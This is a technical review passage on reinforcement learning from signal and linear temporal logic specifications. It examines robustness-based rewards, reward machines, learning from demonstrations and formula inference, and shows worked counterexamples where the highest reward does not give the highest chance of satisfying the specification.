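The best action can also depend on the time left and on the past. Aksaray and colleagues describe a robot at position 2 that must get beyond position 3 before a deadline. With one step left, it must head there, but at the start of the run it may be better to move away first. If it must also stay beyond position 3 for a while, the right action depends on how long it has already been there. Standard Q-learning uses only the current state, so it cannot account for either.

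### Adding past states to the current state

Aksaray and colleagues account for past states by redefining the state as a short window of recent states. They consider formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", where φ covers only a short interval. If φ extends two steps ahead, a window of three states is enough to determine φ's robustness.

The drawback is that the number of possible windows grows quickly with window length. In one of their tests, the robot moves on a grid of 16 cells and must visit regions A and B within every two-step interval. There are 676 possible windows of three states. With the same grid and moves, there are about 479 million windows of ten states.

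They also need per-step rewards whose sum behaves like a minimum or a maximum. For "always φ", the reward after each step is −e^(−βρ), where ρ is the robustness of φ over the latest window and β is a positive constant. With β = 10, the margin of −0.5 in the obstacle example gives a penalty of about 148, while a margin of 1 gives a penalty of less than 0.0001. The worst step therefore determines almost the entire sum. Taking the logarithm of the total penalty, dividing by β and reversing the sign gives −0.5, the correct robustness. For n steps, the error of this approximation is at most (log n)/β, so a large β makes it accurate but also makes the rewards extreme. At β = 50, the value Aksaray and colleagues use in their experiments, the same margin of −0.5 gives a penalty of about 72 billion, and they warn that large values of β slow down learning.

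They state a theorem that the policy learned from such rewards is nearly as good as the best one, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that the policy with the highest average sum also has the highest average logarithm of the sum. Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking of two runs, but not necessarily the ranking of policies by their averages over many runs.

The gap matters for the version of the reward meant to maximise satisfaction probability. With β = 50, that version gives about −1 for each window that violates φ and almost 0 for every other window. Suppose one policy violates φ in one window in every run, while another violates it in ten windows in 30% of its runs and never in the rest. The first averages about −1 and the second about −3, so maximising the reward favours the first policy, even though it never satisfies the formula and the second satisfies it in 70% of its runs.

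In the test with 16 cells, Aksaray and colleagues trained one policy with the robustness reward and another with the satisfaction reward, each for 2,000 episodes, and then ran each policy 500 times. The policy trained for robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of runs, and the one trained for satisfaction did so in 73.2%. They attribute the difference to the partial credit that robustness gives. A run that almost visits both regions in time scores higher than one that goes nowhere near them, whereas the satisfaction reward treats both as failures, so the learner has to search at random.

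This explanation is plausible, but the learning rate complicates the comparison. The rate was 0.95ᵏ in episode k, which shrinks too quickly for the convergence theorem that Aksaray and colleagues cite. By episode 300 it is about 0.0000002, so neither policy could change much in the remaining 1,700 episodes. The experiment shows which reward led to a good policy sooner, but it doesn't show which would lead to a better policy after enough training.

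### A temporal logic for finite runs

Li and colleagues instead used truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). In the version of STL they considered, every temporal operator needs a time limit. They object that someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge may not care how long each movement takes, and that too tight a limit could make the task impossible for the robot's motors. As in STL, TLTL formulas use inequalities and have a robustness, but they need no time limits and apply to finite runs of any length. "Always" therefore means "until the end of the episode", so satisfying a formula guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards.

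They use policy search, which avoids the need for a reward at every step. The robot makes a batch of attempts, the program calculates one robustness value for each whole attempt, and the policy moves towards the attempts that scored best. The policy has separate parameters for each time step, so it can behave differently early and late in an episode. But it doesn't record what the robot has done, so these parameters substitute for memory only if attempts follow roughly the same schedule.

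On the simulated arm's task with one target and two obstacles, a carefully tuned hand-written reward based on distances did about as well as using robustness as the reward. When the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order, robustness did much better, and a hand-written reward with a few fixed values produced no useful policy. Li and colleagues judged every policy by its robustness. This favours the policies trained on robustness, but total rewards could not be compared because the rewards were scaled differently.

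The minimum and maximum are not differentiable everywhere, which rules out many efficient optimisation methods. In *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) smooth them with the same exponential approximation that Aksaray and colleagues used. Their algorithm adjusts each recorded attempt to raise its smoothed robustness, keeps the adjustment small so the result stays physically plausible, and then fits the policy to the improved attempts. Its objective is still the average robustness over all runs.

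### High average robustness is not safety

In an uncertain environment, the average hides how often a policy fails. Suppose that one policy has a robustness of +10 in half its runs and −1 in the other half, while another always has +0.5:

| Policy | Average robustness | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| +10 or −1 with equal chance | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Always +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A learner that maximises average robustness can choose a policy that violates the formula in half of its runs. For example, if the formula requires a car to keep its distance from pedestrians, very wide gaps in some runs can offset collisions in others.

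An average robustness still gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability if the highest possible robustness is known. Runs that violate the formula have a robustness of 0 or less, so the average is at most the satisfaction probability times the maximum, and the satisfaction probability is at least the average divided by the maximum. In Aksaray and colleagues' test, the regions are one unit wide, so no run can score more than 0.5. The policy trained for robustness averaged 0.422, which implies a satisfaction probability of at least 0.84. For the policy in the table that scores +10 or −1, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.45.

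A designer can limit the problem by capping robustness. With a cap of 0.5, the first policy in the table averages −0.25 and the second 0.5, so the learner picks the safe one. Large negative scores can still distort the average unless the designer caps them too. As the two caps approach zero, the score is reduced to whether the formula was satisfied or violated, and the learner loses the partial credit that made robustness useful for learning.

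*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) points out that the probability of satisfying a specification does not measure how much each run satisfies or violates it. Two policies may each violate a distance requirement in 1% of runs, one by a centimetre and the other by several metres. The paper proposes applying risk measures to the distribution of robustness instead of using a single probability.

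### Timers instead of a full history

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) makes satisfaction probability the main objective and uses robustness only as a secondary one. Bozkurt and colleagues reject average robustness as the objective for the reason shown above. Their method follows the same steps as the methods for LTL.

STL formulas contain deadlines, so the automaton has to measure time. Bozkurt and colleagues use a one-clock alternating timed automaton. Its states are called locations, and each active copy of the automaton has a clock that it can reset. An "or" in the automaton gives the learner a choice, like the ε-actions for LTL. An "and" splits the automaton into several copies, all of which must accept the run. Each new deadline starts a new copy with its clock at zero.

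The learner therefore needs only a list of the active copies with their locations and clocks, not the entire history. Bozkurt and colleagues add this list to the state. They also record the time between observations, which may vary, and evaluate the formula only when an observation occurs. If the robot enters and leaves an unsafe region between two observations, this does not count as a violation.

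Their example requires a robot to reach a target region eventually and, from then on, to return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The region covers positions 3 to 5. Its automaton works as follows:

- **Searching** is the starting location. The learner decides when to leave it and commit to the second half of the requirement.
- **Watching** is an accepting location. If the robot leaves the region, one copy keeps watching and another starts a timer.
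- **Timer running** is not accepting. It leads to **back in time**, which is accepting, or to **too late**, which is not.

To reward wide margins as well, the method treats each position as if the sensor had added some noise. A robot well inside the region counts as inside with probability 1, and a robot exactly on the boundary with probability 0.5. The probability then flows through the automaton, and each "and" divides it equally among the new copies. The reward is a small constant r times the total probability in accepting locations. With r = 0.1, four observations from the paper give:

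| Position | Watching | Timer running | Back in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (the learner commits) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At position 3.1 the robot is inside the region by only 0.1, so it counts as inside with probability 0.6. Half of the remaining 0.4 stays in the watching state and the other half starts a timer. By the last row that timer has been running for 1.2 time units, and the 0.1 that has not yet moved to "back in time" is permanently lost. The robot was never outside the region in the last three rows, but it lost reward because it stayed too close to the edge. This is how the method encourages robust behaviour. The reward therefore measures satisfaction under imagined noise as well as in the actual run.

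Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also combine STL with reward machines, but in their method a designer writes the machine by hand and uses short STL formulas to detect the events that change its state. Such a machine is easier to read than a large automaton, but the designer, rather than a translation from a formula, must make sure that its highest reward corresponds to satisfying the whole task.

### Can the return be exactly 1?

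Bozkurt and colleagues reuse the scheme with two discount factors from the earlier work on LTL. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting locations and 1 − r² in other locations. Their Proposition 1 states that a policy with an expected return of 1, the highest possible, satisfies the formula with probability 1.

Their argument for Proposition 1 shows that the return is 1 only if the learner receives the full reward r at every step, starting with the first, so no probability may ever be in a non-accepting location. A robot cannot meet this condition for a formula such as F goal unless it starts at the goal, because the automaton is in a non-accepting location at every step until the robot arrives. With r = 0.01, a robot that always reaches the goal after 20 such steps satisfies the formula with certainty, but its return is 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.998, so Proposition 1 does not apply to it.

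The same holds for deadlines. In the example above, a robot that leaves the region and always gets back in time still spends some steps with a timer running, so its return stays below 1. The return can stay below 1 even for a pure safety formula. If the imagined noise follows a logistic distribution, one of the options in the paper, no position counts as safe with probability exactly 1.

The proposition is therefore true, but for many formulas no policy meets its condition. A more useful result would bound the satisfaction probability of a policy whose return is 0.99.

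Bozkurt and colleagues argue that when the learner resolves the automaton's choices, the return is in general a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. But they average the rewards of the copies that an "and" creates, which can push the return above that probability. Suppose a formula requires a robot to stay safe and to visit two targets. A robot that never moves satisfies the first part and fails the second, so it collects 50% of the full reward at every step, although its satisfaction probability is 0. Another policy might complete the task in 40% of its runs and enter an unsafe region almost immediately in the others. It would collect about 40% of the full reward on average, so the learner would choose the policy that never moves.

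### Results on five control tasks

The experiments use five simulated environments: a cart with a pole (CartPole), two robotic arms that reach for or push objects (Reacher and Pusher), a robotic manipulator (Fetch) and a dexterous hand (Adroit). Bozkurt and colleagues removed the environments' own rewards, so the cart, for example, did not have to balance its pole. The formula refers to a single horizontal position x in each environment, rescaled to start near 0.

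The partial task requires the robot to reach x > 3, then x < −3, and to stay between −6 and 6 throughout. The full task also requires the robot to return to the area between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to a target region. Each step in a target region starts another timer, so about 30 can be running at once. The memory list held up to 50 entries, and the method treats anything that no longer fits as a failure.

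The comparison methods received a reward at every step equal to the robustness of the run so far. Some also received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, while another used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. Bozkurt and colleagues trained all methods with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, for 400,000 steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

On the partial task, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1. It beat the comparison methods in every environment except Fetch, where they were competitive. On the full task, the comparison methods did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible satisfaction rate. A version without the imagined noise satisfied the formula about as often, but usually by smaller margins. The noise therefore appears to improve robustness, while most of the gain in satisfaction comes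 from the automaton.

These results are good evidence that the method can meet deadlines that a learner with only a history and a robustness reward fails to meet. They do not show whether the memory list or the new reward caused the improvement, because the comparison methods lacked both. The reported robustness averages also count every negative score as 0, which hides how badly failed runs violated the formula. Before plotting the learning curves, Bozkurt and colleagues applied a filter that replaces each value with the highest one nearby, so the curves can hide temporary drops.

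The experiments also do not test the scheme in the theory, because both discount factors were 0.99. In the theory, an accepting factor of 0.99 goes with a factor of 0.9999 elsewhere. A delay of 100 steps before acceptance would then reduce the return by about 1%, but with 0.99 everywhere it reduces it by 63%. Every formula in the experiments also requires the robot to travel to two targets first, so no policy could reach a return of 1, and Proposition 1 does not apply to any of the learned policies.

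Two formulas in the paper are probably misprinted. The first gives the robustness of "φ and ψ" as the larger of the two values, but the standard definition takes the smaller. Only the standard definition fits the paper's claim that no run can score more than 1.5 on these tasks, since at x = 4.5 the robot is 1.5 inside the target region and 1.5 away from the unsafe one. The second requires x to be at least 2 and at most −2 in the central area, which is impossible. The text correctly describes this area as between −2 and 2.

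### Fixing the times in advance

These methods need much of their memory because an STL formula doesn't fix when things will happen. Two other recent methods set these times before the robot moves, then use reinforcement learning to keep to the schedule.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) breaks the formula into subgoals with specific times. If a robot has to visit A and B within 160 steps, the program might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The learner can then receive a reward at every step for approaching the next subgoal, and it needs only a record of completed subgoals instead of the full history. The program tries many schedules and uses the learner's value estimates to find promising ones. Across five simulated environments, the method improved the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the best alternative. It does not handle formulas that contain "or" or have the form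 "always eventually", so it cannot be used for the requirement to visit A and B every three minutes.

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from a tube, a region of permitted states that changes over time. Every run that stays inside the tube must satisfy the formula. The learner then needs to know only its current state and the time. The method covers all of STL but needs a valid tube in advance, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

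The reward is the distance to the edge of the tube, positive inside and negative outside. For a box-shaped tube, Jagabathula and colleagues add up the margins in each dimension. If both directions have equal weight, a robot that is 0.2 outside the tube in one direction and 0.5 inside it in another receives a reward of +0.3, even though it has left the tube and lost the guarantee.

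## Inferring a reward from a specification and demonstrations

The methods described so far derive the reward from the formula alone, so the learner has to explore to find out how to satisfy it. Often a person could show the robot how to do the task by guiding its arm or steering it with a joystick. Some researchers therefore combine formulas, which state what the robot must achieve and avoid, with demonstrations, which show one way of doing it. The result is again a reward function for a reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise, so the robot still has to explore.

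### What demonstrations leave out

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations alone, by looking for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. Usually many reward functions fit. Suppose ten people steer the robot with two routes to its goal, and all of them take the slow route. The pit appears in none of the recordings. The recordings fit F goal ∧ G ¬pit and F goal equally well, and a learner that infers only F goal may later switch to the fast route.

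*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) gives an example in which two demonstrations bring a robot to a lamp within 15 seconds. Both satisfy the goal formula, but only one avoids the wall, and distinguishing them requires a second formula about the wall. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy object that most methods assume the demonstrations are enough to learn the task. That assumption often fails when there are safety requirements that the demonstrations did not show. Their system lets an expert add such requirements in LTL and converts them into a penalty for the learner to minimise.

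A demonstration also covers only one starting position and one set of disturbances. Puranic (2024) warns in *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* that a policy inferred from the demonstration may act unsafely when either changes.

### From scores to rewards

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses STL formulas to evaluate demonstrations, which may be imperfect, and builds a reward from the results. Puranic's thesis describes the method in detail. The method assumes that the formulas match the task, that the robot observes the full state, and that at least one demonstration satisfies every requirement.

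A person first divides the requirements into hard ones, mostly safety requirements of the form "always φ", and soft ones, which usually concern performance. In Puranic's grid worlds, avoiding obstacles is hard, while reaching the goal and reaching it quickly are soft. The person then draws a graph with arrows from each requirement to those that depend on it. With n requirements, the weight of a requirement is

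w = n − (the number of requirements that come before it in the graph).

In the grid worlds, the weights are 3 for avoiding obstacles, 2 for reaching the goal and 1 for speed. A softmax raises e to the power of each weight and divides each result by their sum, which gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The score of a demonstration is the weighted sum of its robustness values, rescaled to a common range. The method then turns the scores into rewards for states:

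1. A good demonstration satisfies every requirement. If it has L states and a score of r, its state number l receives the reward r × l/L, so the rewards rise towards the end. With five states and a score of 0.5, they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.
2. A bad demonstration violates a hard requirement. Only the states where the violation occurs receive its score r, and all its other states receive 0, because they may also belong to a safe run.
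3. The program ranks the demonstrations by score, multiplies each one's rewards by its rank, with more weight for better demonstrations, and adds everything up into a single map of rewards.

These definitions do not cover demonstrations that are safe but never reach the goal, although some of the experiments include them. In continuous spaces, the robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the program fits a neural network or another regression model to the rewards to estimate them for new states.

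If the robot's actions sometimes fail, the method increases the rewards to draw the robot back towards the demonstrated path. For a failure probability of p and a demonstration of L states, it divides the demonstration's score by (1 − p)^(L−1). When p = 0.2, this multiplies the score of a ten-state demonstration by about 7 and that of a 20-state demonstration by about 69. If two good demonstrations of these lengths start with the same score, the slower one produces rewards about nine times as large, even though one requirement is to be quick.

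### A violation can earn a positive reward

The rule for bad demonstrations works only if their scores are negative. Puranic says that they will be, but a weighted sum does not guarantee it. Take one hard requirement and one soft requirement that depends on it. Their weights are 2 and 1, or about 0.73 and 0.27 after the softmax. A demonstration with a robustness of −0.2 on the hard requirement and +1 on the soft one has a score of

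0.73 × (−0.2) + 0.27 × 1 ≈ +0.12.

The rule gives this positive reward to exactly the states where the robot violated the hard requirement. Puranic also assumes a negative score when arguing that the rewards agree with the formulas. In an environment with random moves, a positive score gives the violating states a higher reward than their neighbours, so they attract the robot instead of repelling it.

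The ranking can make this worse. Suppose a second demonstration narrowly satisfies both requirements, with +0.05 on the hard one and +0.1 on the soft one. Its score is about 0.06, so the bad demonstration ranks first. If the higher-ranked demonstration counts double, the violating states receive a reward of about 0.25, while the last state of the safe demonstration receives 0.06.

The grid worlds do not reveal this problem, because entering an obstacle is the worst possible violation there. If it scores −1 and the two soft requirements both score +1, the total is still about −0.33. Small violations are more likely in continuous spaces. In Puranic's driving task, the car must stay at least 3 units from a pothole, so passing at 2.9 units is a violation of only 0.1 before rescaling. Giving hard requirements more weight would not solve the problem, because the driving task has two of them, and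 a wide margin from the edge of the road can offset driving too close to the pothole.

A simple check would prevent the error. If a demonstration violates a hard requirement, the program could ignore the soft requirements and give the violating states the hard requirement's negative robustness.

### What the learning step corrects

Puranic acknowledges that a bad demonstration can outrank a good one and relies on the last stage to compensate. This stage uses Q-learning or another standard algorithm, with two changes:

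- At every step, the learner adds the robustness of the run so far, summed over the hard requirements, to the reward from the map.
- The episode ends as soon as the run violates a hard requirement.

Ending the episode after a violation usually makes violations less attractive, because the robot loses all later rewards. It does not keep the robot safe during training, because the violation has already happened. The added robustness can be too small to outweigh a wrong reward. If the program rescales the map in the last example so that its highest value is 1, the violating states give a reward of 1, and the added robustness subtracts only 0.2.

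Puranic writes that the addition "behaves similar to" potential-based reward shaping, a technique for speeding up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this works if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When a program adds up these extra rewards over a run, with discounting, everything cancels except the potentials at the start and the end.

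Puranic's method adds the robustness itself to the reward, rather than a discounted difference between two values, so the added terms don't cancel. Suppose a robot waits forever in a safe place where its robustness stays at 0.5. With γ = 0.99, it collects 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 from the added terms. A robot that reaches the goal in ten steps, which ends the episode, collects less than 5. Even if the map adds another 5 along the way, waiting gives the higher total. The rule therefore has a weakness, but it didn't cause an observed failure, since the policies in Puranic's experiments reached their goals.

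Like other rewards based on robustness, the addition also depends on the history, which Q-learning on the current state alone cannot take into account.

The claim about shaping also conflicts with the claim about compensation. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it cannot correct a map that makes a violating policy the best one. An addition that corrects such a map must change the best policy, so the theorem does not apply to it.

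### Fewer demonstrations than inverse reinforcement learning

Puranic compared the method with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats imperfect demonstrations as random deviations from good behaviour. The tasks included grids with obstacles, a frozen lake with holes, and a car that must climb a hill, with its positions and speeds divided into a grid. The two methods used the following numbers of demonstrations:

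| Task | Inverse reinforcement learning | Formulas and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| 4 × 4 frozen lake | 150 | 4 |
| 8 × 8 frozen lake | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

Inverse reinforcement learning received nearly optimal demonstrations, while the other method received a mixture of good and bad ones. When moves were partly random, inverse reinforcement learning needed about 300 demonstrations on the 5 × 5 grid and more than 1,000 on the larger lake. Even with 300, it gave a positive reward to a cell containing an obstacle. It also failed to recover a reward for visiting two goals in sequence from 300 demonstrations, although the other method learned one from two demonstrations. On the mountain car task, both methods found very similar rewards.

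These results show that formulas can replace many demonstrations, but not that the method is better at learning from demonstrations. Its formulas measure the distance to the obstacles and the goal, so they already specified what to avoid, while inverse reinforcement learning had to infer this from runs that avoided the obstacles. A better comparison would be a learner with the same formulas and no demonstrations, which would show how much the demonstrations add. Puranic did find that on the frozen lake the method explored less than Q-learning with a hand-written reward.

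The evidence on safety is weaker. On a 5 × 5 grid where 20% of moves went wrong, the learned policy reached the goal in about 81 of 100 trials, but this figure does not separate collisions from other failures. For the driving task, Puranic used eight demonstrations, including one in which the car drove through the pothole and another in which it left the road. The inferred rewards matched the positions of the goal, the pothole and the road's edges, but the neural network's input included a label for which of these regions each position belonged to.

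Puranic defines the aim as inferring a reward whose resulting policy satisfies all the requirements. Puranic adds in a footnote that the ideal procedure would include verification, but "we just empirically check for consistencies" with the specifications. The experiments therefore show how the policies behaved in the tests, but do not establish the probability that a policy satisfies the specifications.

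### Later versions keep the weighted sum

Drawing the graph by hand becomes impractical with many requirements. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) introduces PeGLearn, an algorithm that infers the graph from the demonstrations. For each demonstration, it draws an arrow from one requirement to another if the first has a clearly higher robustness. It then averages the arrows over all demonstrations and cancels those that point in opposite directions. The weights follow from the graph as before.

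The requirement that the demonstrators satisfied by the widest margin now gets the largest weight. If they met the distance requirement by a margin of 0.1 and the time limit by 0.8, speed gets a weight of 0.73 and safety 0.27. The demonstration with −0.2 for safety and +1 for speed then scores about +0.68 instead of +0.12. Puranic and colleagues write that a hard safety constraint matters more than performance, but their algorithm does not distinguish between the two.

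One test of PeGLearn used a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal among three obstacles, with 30 demonstrations, half of them failures. In 100 trials, policies trained on the learned reward succeeded 79% of the time with one learning algorithm and 90% with another, compared with 81% and 93% for an expert's hand-written reward. In another test, 146 people rated driving videos and ranked three requirements by how well the driver had met them. PeGLearn's rankings differed from theirs in 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66% for random rankings. This is evidence that the graph describes how people drove, but it doesn't test which requirement should come first.

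A further version, AL-STL, updates the reward during training, using the best runs that the learner has found so far. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, give each run the score

(sum of all robustness values) − λ × (sum of the differences between every pair of values),

where λ is at least 0 and below 1. The penalty discourages runs that do very well on one requirement and badly on another. For the run with −0.2 and +1, the score is 0.8 − 1.2λ. A run that satisfies both requirements by 0.05 scores 0.1, so the violating run wins whenever λ is below about 0.58. A value of λ close to 1 prevents this when there are two requirements, because the score is then close to twice the lower robustness. With three requirements, however, any λ above 0.5 means that widening the largest margin lowers the score, even if it is the safety margin.

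Puranic and colleagues prove that each update improves the average score of the stored runs, provided the learner keeps exploring. A run that violates a requirement can still have a high score, so a higher average does not imply a higher probability of satisfying the requirements. They leave verification and probabilistic guarantees to future work.

With five demonstrations per task, simulated robot arms reached a target pose in over 99% of trials, placed a cube correctly in 96 of 100 tests and opened a door in all 100. Other methods needed between 16 and 100 demonstrations for similar results. The requirements in these tasks are about success and speed, so the experiments do not test whether the method respects a hard safety requirement. The demonstrations also came from agents trained with an expert's hand-written reward, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

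### Learning the formula itself

In all these versions, a person still writes the formulas. In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues addressed the problem of inferring the specification itself from demonstrations. *Learning Symbolic and Subsymbolic Temporal Task Constraints from Bimanual Human Demonstrations* (2024) learns the timing constraints between actions from human demonstrations, and contrasts this with the approach of Puranic and colleagues. It describes such constraints as a heuristic for causality when there is too little information to do better. If everyone picks up the cup before the bottle, the order may be necessary or just a habit.

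Labelled examples help, but they identify only the differences that they contain. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, look for an LTL formula over finite runs that every good run satisfies and every bad run violates. In their example, a robot collects rubbish from an office (o) and takes it through a hallway (h) to a container (c), and there is also a wet area (w):

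| Run | Label | Places visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | h h h h o h c h |
| 2 | bad | h h h h c h o h h |
| 3 | bad | h h h h h o w c h h h |
| 4 | bad | h h h h h w o w c w w |

The formula F(o ∧ F X c), "visit the office and later the container", separates run 1 from run 2. Neither run enters the wet area, so they contain no information about whether the robot may do so. Runs 3 and 4 also visit the office before the container, so the formula no longer separates the runs correctly once they are included. Raha and colleagues then give F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w, which adds "never enter the wet area".

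Even these four runs fit more than one formula. The much shorter X X X X o, "be in the office at the fifth step", also separates run 1 from the other three, and it permits the wet area. Raha and colleagues define the exact problem as finding the smallest formula that fits, so solving it exactly for these four runs would not produce the safety requirement. Further runs would rule out the shorter formula, but to teach the robot to avoid the wet area, someone has to supply runs that enter it and label them bad. A simulator can produce such runs safely, but on a physical robot each one violates the safety requirement.

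Good runs alone are even less informative, because a formula that permits everything fits them all. Preferring stricter formulas avoids this, but the strictest formula that fits forbids whatever the demonstrators happened not to do.

Finding the smallest formula is also NP-hard, even for small parts of the logic, so exact methods soon become too slow. Raha and colleagues' algorithm builds short formulas that list events in order, combines them with "and" and "or", and improves its answer for as long as it runs. It excludes the "until" operator and may return a formula longer than necessary.

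Real labels and recordings contain errors, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) tries to handle uncertain demonstrations. Raha and colleagues handle errors by letting the formula misclassify a small share of the runs. This tolerance can remove a safety requirement. For example, if two of 100 runs enter the wet area and the formula may misclassify 5%, a formula without "never enter the wet area" is acceptable as long as it classifies the other 98 runs correctly. The preference for short formulas favours leaving the requirement out.

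## When the highest reward is not the highest chance of satisfaction

A reward derived from LTL can favour a policy that does not have the highest probability of satisfying the formula, even if the formula states what the designer wanted, the automaton is correct and the learner finds the best policy for its reward. Discounting is the most common cause, and the example of the robot with two routes shows how it can have this effect.

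### How the discount factor decides the route

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. The fast route reaches the goal after one step with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. On the slow route, the robot arrives with probability q at each step and otherwise stays at the start. The value V of this route therefore satisfies V = γ(q + (1 − q)V), which gives

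V = qγ / (1 − (1 − q)γ).

For q = 0.05, this is about 0.487. A learner that maximises the reward takes the fast route and ends in the pit one time in ten, although the slow route satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬pit with probability 1. More training would not help, because the fast route is the best policy for this reward.

The slow route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9942, and a slower route needs an even higher γ:

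| Chance of arriving per step | Average wait | The slow route wins only if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.9942 |
| 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.9994 |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 steps | 0.99994 |

The satisfaction probabilities are 1 for the slow route and 0.9 for the fast one in every row. Each step of waiting reduces the reward by a fraction of about 1 − γ. For the slow route to have the higher expected reward, the total reduction from waiting has to be smaller than the 0.1 difference in satisfaction probability, so 1 − γ has to be less than roughly 0.1 divided by the average number of steps spent waiting.

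The scheme with two discount factors has the same weakness. Suppose a single number r sets both factors, as in the version for STL, with 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² elsewhere. With r = 0.1, the fast route has a value of 0.891 and the slow one 0.832, so the learner chooses the fast route. With r = 0.05, the values are 0.898 and 0.952, and it chooses the slow one. But if the slow route's chance per step is 0.005, its value at r = 0.05 is 0.666, and the learner chooses it only if r is below about 0.024.

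The error can be much larger for a pure safety specification. Suppose a robot at the edge of a pit must never fall in, and falling in gives a reward of −1. If it crosses a plank, it falls with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe forever. If it stays at the edge, it falls with probability 0.001 at each step, so it is certain to fall eventually. With γ = 0.95, the expected discounted reward is −0.095 for crossing and about −0.019 for staying. The learner therefore stays and satisfies the specification with probability 0, although crossing would satisfy it with probability 0.9. It crosses only if γ is above about 0.991.

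### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that a cleverer discounted reward cannot solve this problem. They consider the formula F b and an MDP with the same shape as the robot's two routes. For every reward machine and every discount factor, they find transition probabilities for which a policy with the highest return does not have the highest probability of reaching b. The argument runs as follows:

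1. The designer chooses the reward machine and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities.
2. In one possible environment, the fast route always reaches the goal and the slow route never does. The reward must work there too, so reaching the goal at once must earn more than waiting forever, by some margin.
3. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some late step t add up to less than half of this margin. A run that reaches the goal only after step t therefore earns almost the same as one that waits forever.
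4. In another possible environment, the slow route's chance per step is so small that the robot almost always waits longer than t steps, and the fast route has a slight chance of failure. The slow route now has a satisfaction probability of 1, but the fast route still has the higher return.

The proof holds even if the machine has infinitely many states, so it covers every discounted reward based on the history. Alur and colleagues note that a small change extends the proof to safety specifications.

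The result still allows a suitable reward for one particular environment, because a designer who knows its transition probabilities can choose γ accordingly. But that designer could also compute the best policy without exploration.

### Average reward

A learner can instead maximise its long-run average reward, which is the limit of the average reward per step as the number of steps grows. Alur and colleagues show that, for reaching a goal and for safety, this can also maximise the probability of satisfying the specification. For F goal, a two-state reward machine gives 0 at each step until the robot reaches the goal and 1 from then on. The long-run average is then 1 if the robot ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected average equals its satisfaction probability. For G ¬pit, the machine gives 1 at each step until the robot enters the pit and 0 from then on.

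For the robot with two routes, the long-run average is 0.9 for the fast route and 1 for the slow one, no matter how slow it is. A short trial can still be misleading, because the robot spends about 20 steps waiting on the slow route. That route averages only about 0.8 over the first 100 steps, but about 0.98 over 1,000.

It is harder to design rewards for visiting a state infinitely often. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger. A robot that returns every 100 steps satisfies G F charger but averages only 0.01 per step. Another robot reaches the charger and stays there with probability 0.5, and otherwise never gets there. Its expected average is 0.5, so a learner that maximizes average reward would choose the second robot's policy, even though it satisfies the specification with probability only 0.5.

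A machine with more memory could give a reward of 1 at every step up to 100 steps after a visit. The careful policy would then average 1, but a robot that returns every 10,000 steps would average about 0.01. Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that uses only the labels has such a weakness. During a long stretch without the charger, a finite machine must enter a loop of states, and the reward in this loop has to be lower than the reward for staying at the charger. If visits are rare enough, the average falls close to the lower value.

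This proof applies to a single machine that has to work in every MDP. A designer who knows the states and actions could build a machine that uses them in addition to the labels. Alur and colleagues left open whether this is enough for all LTL formulas.

### Schemes with an unknown threshold

The schemes of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. cover all LTL formulas, but only above a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Even the rewarded sink, which uses an average reward instead of discounting, has such a threshold. Alur et al. report that designers usually pick a large default value.

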